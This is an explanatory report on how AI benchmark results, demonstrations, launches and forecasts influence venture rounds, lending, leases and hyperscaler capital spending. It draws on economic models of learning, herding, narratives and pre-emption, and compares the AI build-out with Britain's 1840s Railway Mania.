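# How Public Evidence of AI Capability Affects Venture Funding and Compute Investment

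## How AI is financed and what counts as capability evidence

Capability evidence is public information about what AI systems can do or soon will do, such as test scores, demonstrations, new models and forecasts. Investors in AI companies, chips and data centres say they use it. Its effect on how they invest is harder to establish, because they also watch revenue, the price of credit and one another, and good test scores and good sales figures can come out in the same week.

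AI companies need so much money mainly to pay for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity they use to train and run their models. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. They rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data-centre fleets, and from smaller specialists, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave. The hyperscalers include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, which builds mostly for its own use. The categories overlap, because Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models. Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power supply. It is the published figure that most closely reflects what companies build.

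A rise in share prices, a new funding round and a new data centre result from decisions by different people with different money, and any one can happen without the others. News reports often conflate them.

### Four kinds of money

In a venture round, a private company sells new shares to professional investors at a negotiated price. The investment decisions are made by partners in venture funds, managers of state investment funds and, quite often, executives of large technology companies, so a few dozen people can settle a very large round within weeks. The money goes to the company, and the investors cannot ask for it back, though some rounds pay out in instalments that depend on conditions. The investors also have no daily market in which to sell their shares. The agreed price stands until the next deal, so a private valuation can look steady for months while opinion about the company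 changes completely.

By contrast, anyone can trade listed shares. Their price moves within seconds of news, and a buyer can resell them the next morning at the current price. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on a single day in October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). But nearly all of this trading passes existing shares between investors, and a company receives money only when it sells new ones. Even the richest companies have begun to turn to new shares for money. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting stock in January 2027, partly to support investment (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls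 37 pct*).

Banks, bond buyers and private credit funds decide whether to lend. At best, they earn interest and get their principal back, however well the technology turns out, so they care whether the borrower's revenue will last as long as the loan. Existing debt stays until the borrower repays it or defaults, but new lending can stop quickly. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures that put global AI-related debt issuance at $113 billion in June 2026 and $23 billion in September. Two months are too few to show a trend, since a few big deals can swing either figure, but Mills also reports that JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed tighter credit.

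Leases work much like debt, except that a developer or landlord provides the building and the technology company promises years of rent. These commitments have grown very fast. Meta's future data-centre lease obligations rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, according to eMarketer's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) document that Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as fiscal 2031. How much of this a company could cancel, and at what cost, depends on contracts that outsiders mostly cannot see.

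The last kind of money is the hyperscalers' own cash, from advertising, software, retail and cloud services. Their executives and boards can spend it without outside approval, and they revise their public guidance every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta going from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Companies can cut next year's budget more easily than they can undo last year's spending, and how long the effects of that spending last depends on what they bought. Alphabet's servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to forty. Microsoft now puts about three quarters of its capital expenditure into short-lived assets such as processors, up from half the year before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期*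 (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. If a company stops buying such assets, its stock of them shrinks fairly soon.

Used chips have a market. In the summer of 2026, Oracle, a software company that has become a large builder of data centres, renewed or resold every expiring contract for graphics processors at 20% above the old price, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a report on Oracle's call with analysts. Most of the chips were at least four years old. That is reassuring for an owner while compute is scarce, but it would help much less if many owners wanted to sell at once.

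For years this cash let hyperscalers build without depending on what lenders or shareholders thought of AI, but they now have less of it to spare. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of its operating cash flow, by Rijo's figures, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes alongside the stock. Fitzgerald finds that free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) was negative at Amazon and Meta too in that quarter. Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Lenders' and shareholders' views of AI matter more as these companies rely more on outside financing.

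### How much the largest companies spend

Wachter and Wachter collected the 2022 to 2025 figures below from company filings and earnings calls. The last column gives each company's latest guidance, taken from Fitzgerald's table for the first four companies and from Holloway's *Oracle Q1 Results* (2026) for Oracle.

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
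| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 90–95 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 810–835 |

The figures somewhat exaggerate the growth from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft's earlier figures are for fiscal years ending in June, while its guidance is for calendar 2026, so its increase from $65 billion to $170 billion spans eighteen months. Oracle's guidance is for the year to May 2027, two years after the period in the 2025 column. With Wachter and Wachter's 2026 figure for Oracle, $65 billion, the total would be $785–805 billion, still more than double the year before. They estimate that the five companies' spending was equivalent to 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and, using a slightly older forecast of $755 billion, will be 2.4% in 2026. These ratios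 are rough because the companies also build abroad.

ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes roughly 75% of the five companies' planned spending to AI infrastructure. Amazon's total, for example, also includes warehouses. The table leaves out some big builders, such as SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

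A larger budget also doesn't necessarily mean more capacity. eMarketer notes that Amazon cited more expensive memory chips when it raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to the same cause. Physical counts are a better measure of capacity where companies give them. According to 龙, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity to customers in one quarter, with more than 300,000 graphics processors.

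### Kinds of capability evidence

**Test scores and leaderboards** come from academics, independent evaluators and the labs themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. Some leaderboards rank models by such scores, and others by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. An investor who uses a score to predict profit has to assume that the tasks resemble paid work, that the answers were not in the model's training data, and that customers will pay for better performance. Customers can also see public rankings, which makes it easier for them to switch when a competitor's cheaper model catches up.

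**Cost and efficiency claims**, which come mostly from labs, cloud providers and chip makers, concern the money or compute needed to train a model or to run it at a given level of performance. They are unusually hard for investors to interpret because cheaper AI may raise margins, start a price war, reduce the need for chips, or create so many new uses that the need for chips grows. In a passage that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta's managers told investors in October 2026 that they expected to make Muse, the company's new and compute-intensive AI system, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that Muse would then turn a profit once its revenue lines were "at scale". Meta may well achieve the efficiency gain, but the profit depends on revenue that had not yet reached the necessary size.

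**Demonstrations and solved problems** show that a system can do something at least once, and outside experts sometimes confirm the result. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, researchers learned a good deal about machine learning, but there was little demand for a Go-playing system. Investors must still judge whether a system can repeat the feat reliably at an acceptable cost, and whether the same ability carries over to something people will pay for.

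**Product launches** are more direct evidence of potential profit because they produce user numbers and sales within weeks, as well as impressions of quality. Investors must still assume that customers will stay and pay more than it costs to serve them. The company that launches the product also writes the announcement. In Meta's (2026) statement on its third-quarter results, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the launch of Muse Wonder, the company's first frontier model, then said, "Our investments are paying off". Yet $63.1 billion of the quarter's $64.6 billion in revenue came from advertising, according to Xinhua. AI may have made the advertising more effective, but the headline figures do not separately show that gain or the return on the new model.

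**Forecasts** come from lab executives, bank analysts, research firms and independent writers. At best, they extrapolate from measurements. As Wachter and Wachter summarise him, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, envisions AI compressing decades of scientific progress into years, with the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. The research firm Gartner, cited by Mills, expects about $7 trillion of such spending through 2030 and no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue. The two forecasts are compatible, so an investor could fully accept Amodei's view of the technology and still need a separate argument about who will collect the gains, and when.

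### From a score to a data centre

Before a test result can lead to a building, somebody has to believe that it reflects a real ability, expect revenue from that ability, find the money, place orders, and then get the thing built. Wachter and Wachter offer a compact model of the earlier steps. They ask how much capital K* a value-maximising AI sector would choose to hold next year, and obtain

K* = z × [α Ω(p) / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)), where Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p e^((1−α)ξ).

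Here z is the sector's present productivity, p is the probability of a sudden jump in productivity over the coming year, and ξ is the size of that jump in logarithms. Capital's share of output is α, the return financiers require is r, and the rate at which equipment loses value is δ. Evidence about what AI does now would work through z, a forecast through p, and the price of credit through r.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the jump at a factor of about 2.7. If α is one third (an illustrative value), raising p from zero to one half increases desired capital by nearly 80%. In theory, then, a believable forecast can justify a great deal of building before productivity changes. But if r and δ total 20% a year and financiers ask for two percentage points more, desired capital falls by about 13%.

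The estimate of 2.7 deserves some caution, however, because Wachter and Wachter infer it from the companies' spending. They assume that the companies invest sensibly and work out what they must believe to spend that much. If executives build partly because their rivals are building, the estimate would partly reflect imitation rather than knowledge about AI.

Each step can also fail for its own reasons. Belief need not lead to expected revenue. In March 2026 demand for AI capacity exceeded supply, but analysts still could not connect the investment with appreciable returns, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Expected revenue does not guarantee finance either. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, but it also had $125 billion of debt and a lower credit rating than its large cloud rivals, according to 凤凰网科技's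 *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. Mills adds that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had become stressed by October. Oracle has responded partly by letting customers prepay or bring their own chips, so capacity can grow without a matching rise in its capital expenditure.

Data centre projects can be delayed even after they are financed. 凤凰网科技 reports that a gas pipeline for Oracle's New Mexico site had fallen behind schedule and the company was still seeking an air permit, though Oracle's managers saw no sign that the project would miss the year's plan. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft took $5 billion off its 2026 guidance in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a fall in planned spending need not reflect a loss of confidence in AI. Even without such setbacks, it takes a long time to go from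 deciding to invest in a data centre to using it. Meta will start paying rent on its part-owned data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029, when AI models will differ from those available when its managers signed.

Spending on compute can also come before the scores. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, as Oracle's chief executive told analysts on the call that 龙 describes. New compute helps produce the next round of scores, so a correlation between scores and spending does not show which came first.

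A company's share price reflects what traders will pay now for a claim on its future profits, and it can move because of interest rates or a rival's bad news as easily as because of AI. It can affect construction indirectly, since a higher price lets a company raise more money per new share, and a long fall may make a board more careful. But share prices and construction spending can move in different directions for a long time. Oracle's shares fell about 22% between the start of 2026 and 10 September, while the S&P 500 rose about 11%. In the quarter to the end of August, Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技.

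## Why investors follow evidence, stories and one another

Suppose a lab publishes a far better benchmark score than anyone expected. Within a month, AI shares rise, a venture fund agrees to a large round, and a hyperscaler raises its budget. The investors may have learned something about the technology. They may also have copied one another, followed a good story, or invested to keep a rival from getting ahead. Economists have modelled each possibility, and each implies something different about who will respond and what would make them stop.

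### Learning what a technology is worth

The simplest explanation is that investors respond sensibly to information. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) show that the shares of innovative companies can rise and then fall steeply even if every investor is rational.

In their model, a new technology would change the economy's productivity by an unknown amount. At first only a few small companies use it, and investors watch how productive those companies are. If the expected gain becomes large enough, the rest of the economy adopts the technology and cannot go back. Good news raises the small companies' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. It also makes economy-wide adoption more likely. Investors can limit the risk from a few small companies by spreading their money, but they can't do that with a technology everyone uses. They therefore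 demand a higher return for holding the shares, which pushes prices down. Expected profits matter more early on, and the added risk matters more as adoption approaches.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy, and the technology was adopted in about 2% of them. In those cases, the new companies' ratio of market value to book value fell by an average of 2.9 over the five years after its peak, and in 5% of them it fell by more than 7.8. Nobody in the model ever expects a fall, and the pattern looks predictable only to people who already know which technologies succeeded.

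The model also gives the smallest expected gain that would justify adoption:

minimum gain = −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology, γ is investors' risk aversion, σ is the standard deviation of their beliefs about the gain, and A grows with the time left to use the technology. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, κ is 0.1, γ is 4 and A is about 18 at the time of the decision. The expected gain must then reach 4.9 percentage points a year if σ is four percentage points, but only 1.7 if σ is two. A benchmark result that only confirmed what investors expected could therefore set off a good deal of building, because it would make them more certain. While adoption is still unlikely, however, the same drop in uncertainty lowers the new companies' share prices. Uncertainty raises their value because growth compounds, so a surprisingly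 good outcome adds more than an equally surprising bad one takes away.

As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi point out that the Nasdaq index's volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002, during the internet boom and bust, and its tendency to move with the wider market doubled. They find a similar though rougher pattern in American railway shares before 1857. Their model predicts this pattern, but the collapse of an irrational boom might also leave shares more volatile. The model is also difficult to apply to AI, because investors in the model learn from the productivity of working companies, whereas a test score is only indirect evidence of productivity. Investors in the model also all have the same information, so they have no reason to copy one another.

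### Copying people who may know more

Real investors know different things. One fund may have watched a customer try a lab's model, while another has heard that the lab's engineers are leaving. A private signal is information that only one investor has. A public signal is information that all investors see and know the others see, such as a published benchmark score. Herding means making the same choice as others because they made it. An information cascade is herding in which people rationally ignore their own private signals. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built the standard model of cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Banerjee (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A simple model of herd behavior*.

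For example, an investment might cost $50 and pay $100 if a technology succeeds and nothing if it fails, with even odds at the start. Each investor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They decide one after another, and each can see what earlier investors did but not why. An investor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

The first two investors each buy only if their own signal is good. If both buy, later investors can infer two good signals, which put the odds of success at 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. If the third investor has a bad signal, it cancels one of the good ones and leaves the probability at 70%. The investment is still worth $70 and costs $50, so the third investor buys. They would also have bought with a good signal, so others learn nothing from their purchase. Every later investor faces the same calculation.

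If the technology is going to fail, the first two investors both receive misleading good signals with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both receive accurate bad ones with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise their signals cancel out and the next two investors start afresh. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that investors with balanced evidence toss a coin, which makes each choice less informative and raises the figure to 24.7%. If investors could see one another's signals, the chance of error would shrink towards zero as the crowd grew, but in a cascade a thousand investors are no more reliable than the two whose matching choices started it.

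Cascades are fragile for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator now publishes a negative result from a test that is right 80% of the time. The probability of success falls from 84% to 58%. An investor with a bad private signal now puts it at 37% and declines, while one with a good signal puts it at 76% and buys. Investors are acting on their private signals again, so the cascade has broken, however many had joined it.

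A broken cascade need not lead to a crash. If the next investor buys, the cascade resumes immediately, whereas a cascade of refusals would start only after two refusals in a row. Under the coin-toss rule, a cascade is even more fragile, and a negative public result would break it even if such results were right only about 57% of the time.

Publishing even a few evaluations may help investors choose correctly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, a population settles on the correct choice 81% of the time without public signals. One public signal per thousand investors raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%. But the calculation assumes that errors in the public signals are independent. Errors in AI benchmarks may not be, since several tests can reward the same narrow skill, or their questions can all have leaked into the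 training data.

*Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors whose information shares a common error, which could come from "excessively promising benchmark tests". In the model, investors all choose at the same time and see roughly how many others invested. If a misleading test makes most of them optimistic, investment is high. Because common errors are rare, each investor takes this as a sign that the technology is good, and they invest more. Over time, though, investment keeps falling short of what a really good technology would attract. The most pessimistic investors drop out, their departure makes the others suspicious, and investment collapses without any new bad news.

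Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted this model to data from the dot-com period and found that it could broadly reproduce the boom and bust. That shows the mechanism is strong enough to matter, but doesn't establish that it caused the dot-com crash, and they offer the benchmark only as an illustration. In their model, the crash happens because the technology was poor all along, whereas in Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices fall as a good technology succeeds. A fall in AI shares would not by itself show which of these had happened.

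### Whether prices stop a cascade

In the cascade example, the price stays at $50 however many people buy. On a stock exchange, a well-informed market would raise it to about $84 after two purchases. An investor with a bad signal would then value the investment at $70 and sell, while one with a good signal would value it at $93 and buy. Everyone would again act on their own information, and the price would reflect that information.

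*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that price changes prevent herding if traders are uncertain only about how much an event affects a share's value. Herding becomes possible if they are also unsure whether anything has happened, for example whether a rumoured breakthrough is real. Even then it need not distort the price, because the market takes into account that a herd's trades carry little information. If traders also can't tell how well informed the others are, herding can misprice a share for a while. This uncertainty about other traders seems likely after a surprising AI result, when few people know who has tested the model properly.

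Venture prices give weaker protection against cascades. A lead investor usually negotiates the price of a round and the other investors pay the same, so the price within a round is fixed, as in the cascade model. The price can rise in the next round, but a small rise may not stop a cascade. In the example, an investor with a bad signal would still buy at $65 and would stop only above $70. A company with plenty of willing investors may well be able to raise its price that far, so steep increases in valuation between rounds could make cascades less likely.

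Two other features of venture rounds have the opposite effect. An investor who thinks a private company is overpriced generally can't bet against it and can only stay out. Refusals also mostly stay private, whereas everyone in the cascade model can see them. Later investors who see five famous funds in a round don't know whether five or fifty others turned it down. A sensible investor would allow for these unseen refusals but would have to guess how many there were.

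Who goes first also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person to choose is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else should copy them immediately, so the whole cascade rests on one signal. If the first person knew slightly less than the others, the second would still use their own judgment, and later followers would learn more. A respected lead investor can therefore fill a round quickly while adding very little information.

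### Protecting a reputation

Fund managers and company executives mostly invest other people's money, and they have their own careers to protect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that such managers may copy others and ignore substantial private information to look able. Copying others can be reasonable for the manager even when it is bad for the people whose money they invest.

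Their explanation assumes that able managers tend to see the same evidence. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that able managers each observe "a piece of the same truth", while the others observe noise. Managers who agree therefore look able, and those who fail together can share the blame.

Imagine two managers, Ann and Ben. Each has an even chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. Able managers receive the same signal as each other, which is right 70% of the time, and the rest receive coin tosses. Success and failure are equally likely at the start. Ann has a good signal and invests. Ben has a bad one. If onlookers take both decisions at face value, they will judge Ben as follows:

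| Probability that Ben is able, as onlookers see it | Technology succeeds | Technology fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ben invests with Ann | 64% | 53% |
| Ben declines | 20% | 47% |

Whatever happens to the technology, Ben looks better if he invests. Even if it fails, he gets more credit for sharing Ann's mistake than he would for correctly staying out. So he invests, although her good signal and his bad one leave the odds even. Onlookers who understand his position will learn nothing from his decision.

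This example makes the extreme assumption that able managers see identical signals. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that reputational herding does not require this. In Scharfstein and Stein's simple model, able managers' signals must be correlated only for one particular starting probability, not in general as Scharfstein and Stein had thought. If success already looks more likely than failure, Ben may copy Ann even when their signals are independent, because he expects a good signal to look right in hindsight. A strong public benchmark score could make success look more likely from the start, and so make managers less willing to act on their doubts.

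Executives of listed companies also have to consider their shareholders. Brandenburger et al. show that managers who care about the current share price may choose what the market favours over what their own better information suggests. For example, a hyperscaler's board might approve a data centre it privately thought too large if it expected investors to punish caution. It would be just as likely to cut a good project if investors turned against spending.

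### Betting on what others will believe

A trader who plans to sell next week cares less about what a share is worth than about what other people will pay for it. In *Herd on the Street*, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show that short-term traders may therefore all study the same information, even if it has nothing to do with a company's value. A leaderboard could move prices this way because traders expect one another to watch it.

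In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) calculate how much extra influence public information gains when people want to match one another. Each investor in their model sees one public signal and one private signal, then chooses an action, such as how much to invest. Investors want their choice to be close to both the right amount, which nobody knows for certain, and what others choose. The weight they put on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, and is written a for the public signal and b for the private one.

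An investor who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). One who also wants to match the others gives it

a/(a + b(1 − r)).

If public and private information are equally precise (a = b = 1), the first formula gives the public signal a weight of one half. With r = 0.8, the second gives it a weight of 1/1.2, or 83%. If a benchmark result makes the right amount of investment look 12% higher than it is, the average investor will invest 10% too much under the second formula, compared with 6% under the first. Errors in private information cancel out across a large crowd, but an error in public information doesn't, because everyone shares it.

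The investors in the model are rational. Each investor knows that the others have all seen the benchmark score but not that investor's own private information. The score is therefore a better guide to what the others think than to the truth, and a better guide still to what they think others think. The more investors want to match the crowd, the more these further rounds of guessing matter.

Noisy benchmarks can improve investors' decisions. Morris and Shin show that better public information can make people's decisions worse, but with r = 0.8, this happens only if private information is more than 8.3 times as precise as public information. Svensson, replying to them, points out that such conditions are very special and that more public information normally helps. In the example, adding the public signal to private information reduces the average squared error in investors' decisions from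 1 to 0.72, even though they overreact to the benchmark. Giving the two signals equal weight would reduce the error to 0.5.

The value of r probably varies a lot between kinds of investor. It should be high for short-term share traders. Venture investors have some reason to care about others' opinions, because the companies they fund will need another round. For data-centre owners r may even be negative, since a competitor's new capacity can push rents down. Morris and Shin find that people who would rather differ from the crowd rely too heavily on their private information. The same score could therefore have too much influence on share prices and too little on construction.

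### Stories that spread

Many people who invest in AI have heard stories about benchmark reports but have never read one. In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation of events that people want to pass on because it stirs others' emotions or seems to serve their own interests. He thinks such stories can cause booms and recessions, and that economists should study their spread much as doctors study the spread of disease.

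For this Shiller borrows the equations that Kermack and McKendrick published for epidemics in 1927, which also appear in his lecture slides for the LSE (2019). The model divides people into those who have not yet heard a story (S), those who are spreading it (I) and those who have lost interest (R), each as a share of the population. If c is the rate at which the story catches on and g the rate at which people tire of it, then

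dS/dt = −cSI, dI/dt = cSI − gI, dR/dt = gI.

The number of people spreading the story grows while cS is greater than g. Suppose c is 0.4 a week and g is 0.1. At the peak, about 40% of the population are repeating the story and a quarter have yet to hear it. The story then fades because there are too few new listeners. If stories drive investment, enthusiasm for AI could decline without any disappointing results, and a modest result could attract a lot of money if it made a good story.

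It is hard to show that stories move the economy. Shiller cites controlled experiments in fields such as marketing and health in which stories strongly affected people's behaviour, but acknowledges that none has shown an effect on the economy and that economic events may produce the stories instead. Rising AI shares, for example, give people something to talk about. Reviewing Shiller's later book for the IMF (2020), Portes complains that it contains remarkably little empirical evidence. Shiller argues there that attention-getting stories "must" drive the decisions of poorly informed people, which Portes calls "assertion, not analysis". A critic at Econlib (2017) likens the original paper to popular articles that explain recessions by analogy with biology and leave out demand shocks and slow-moving prices.

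According to a review published by the LSE, Shiller later held that stories cause events and events also change stories. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if the number of news articles rises along with AI investment, either could be causing the other. A better test would compare two results of similar technical importance, only one of which became famous by accident.

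### Building before a rival does

A company may also build early because a rival would otherwise take its customers. Economists call this pre-emption. A company might build early for this reason even if it doesn't think the rival knows more or care how it looks to others.

In a hypothetical market worth V dollars, two competing companies split the revenue equally if they build at the same pace. If only one builds early, it gets 80% and the other gets 20%. Building early costs an extra $20 billion. Whatever its rival does, a company adds 30% of V to its revenue by building early, so it will do so if V is above about $67 billion.

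Suppose V is $60 billion. Both companies wait, and each earns $30 billion. Then a strong benchmark result convinces them that the market is worth $70 billion, so both build early. Each now earns $35 billion less the extra $20 billion cost of building early, or $15 billion, which is half its earlier profit. Neither would gain by waiting alone, because it would get only 20% of the market, or $14 billion. Their shares could reasonably fall on the day they announced larger budgets, even if every shareholder believed the benchmark.

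This kind of spending is usually less fragile than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people's choices affect one another's payoffs, conformity grows stronger as more people join, and a small shock matters only if people were already close to changing their minds. Here, a disappointing test result would stop construction only if it brought V back below $67 billion. Pre-emption also depends heavily on early builders keeping their customers. If customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, building first is worth much less than in this example.

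### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these motives can affect the same decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in simple cases reputational herding and ordinary cascades produce the same sequence of choices, so a record of who invested after whom is not enough to tell them apart. It also helps to know what investors privately believed, whose money they were using and what eventually made them stop.

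| Explanation | Likely response to a strong benchmark result | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational learning | Investors respond to the part of the result they did not expect | Investors who cannot see others' choices respond just as much |
| Information cascade | Little change if most investors are already buying | Investors buy despite private doubts, and modest public bad news stops many of them |
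| Reputational herding | Managers wait for respected peers, then follow | Hired managers copy more than people investing their own money |
| Overweighting of public signals | Short-term investors respond more than the result's accuracy justifies | A famous test moves prices more than an equally accurate obscure one |
| Narrative | The response depends on how well the story spreads | Similar results have different effects, and interest fades without bad news |
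| Pre-emption | Rivals raise their budgets together, even at the expense of profits | Companies would welcome a slowdown that also bound their rivals |

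## British railways in the 1840s

The Railway Mania was a boom in British railway shares and construction that began in late 1843. Within four years Parliament had approved a network more than five times the size of the existing one, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value. But the boom had a sound beginning, because trains worked, people paid to ride them, and anyone could look up what the existing lines earned.

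The first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. From 1835 it paid dividends of 9 to 10% a year on the amount shareholders had originally paid in. Investors launched many more lines in the mid-1830s. These lines typically cost twice the estimate and looked like a mistake for some years, but by 1844 they were paying more than most alternatives. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the 1830s boom both wildly speculative and profitable. Sceptics had warned against it, so their next warnings carried less weight.

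*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that the ten largest railways' receipts rose by more than 40% between 1843 and 1846, while their mileage grew by only 25%. Interest rates were also low. In April 1844 the government's 3% perpetual bonds reached their face value for the first time in over a century, which made a railway paying 6% look attractive.

Parliament's approval also reassured investors. A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, and before one passed, committees of both Houses heard engineers, traffic experts and hostile witnesses from rival companies. During the 1830s boom, Parliament had told its committees to report whether each line's revenue would cover its upkeep and leave a profit. But the committees examined lines one at a time, and most members knew little about railways.

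### How promoters forecast traffic

To estimate revenue, promoters hired specialists called traffic takers. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reconstructs their methods from newspapers and parliamentary evidence. Their observers usually spent two weeks, day and night, counting stagecoaches on the roads near a proposed line. The traffic takers assumed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one, then doubled the total because a railway would attract more travellers. They usually based revenue on a fare of two old pence a mile (a pound was 240 pence). For goods, they included only what already moved by road and would plausibly switch to rail.

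This crude method produced surprisingly accurate forecasts. Six lines planned in 1836 earned 80% of their forecast revenue in 1843, and Odlyzko estimates that growth had brought them within 5 to 10% of it by 1845. Luck helped, because some errors offset each other. In early 1843 the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid about a third less per mile and their trips were a fifth shorter. Together, these errors left passenger revenue about a fifth below forecast, and further growth closed the gap within two years.

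Railway companies preferred to publicise passenger numbers. Almost everyone, including the boom's opponents, came to believe that traffic had exceeded all expectations, although revenue had only roughly matched them. Investors therefore treated the traffic takers' forecasts as a safe minimum. For the lines Parliament approved in 1845, those forecasts implied a profit of 7% on capital, and many investors hoped for 10%. Passenger numbers were good evidence of demand for railways but a poor guide to what a new line would earn. Benchmark scores are a similarly poor guide to what an AI company will earn.

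The method broke down when promoters planned hundreds of lines at once. Suppose a man regularly took a coach between two towns. One proposed railway might carry him part of the way, a second might carry him further, and a third might run direct. Each line's traffic taker could count him as a customer, so each forecast could be reasonable on its own even though the total was impossible. Unlike an information cascade, this could happen without anyone copying anyone else.

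By 1843 railways already connected most of England's large cities, so later lines tended to serve smaller places or compete with existing ones. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate forecast revenue of £20,000 a year. It earned about half that because two other lines also reached the town, and it cost four times the estimate to build. The branch belonged to the York and North Midland Railway, whose shareholders later set up a committee of investigation. According to Odlyzko, the committee found that the company's lines from before 1845 returned 7.65%, those approved in 1845 returned 4.15%, and those approved in 1846 returned 0.07%. Campbell, citing a newspaper report of the inquiry, gives only 0.6% for the 1845 lines, but the decline is steep in both versions.

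New lines also hurt the old ones. An established company that feared a competitor often built or bought branches, and the profits of its good main line then had to support several bad extensions, which left less for shareholders.

### Mileage, money and share prices

Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. The figure fell to 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850. By 1852 about 7,300 miles were open, roughly 60% of the network that Parliament had approved. The table uses Odlyzko's figures, and the shares of GDP are calculated from them.

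| Year | Miles open | Railway investment, £ million | Investment as share of GDP | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 6,032 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 1,918 |

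British railway investment peaked at 7.3% of GDP in 1847, about three times the share of US GDP that Wachter and Wachter estimate for the five big technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026.

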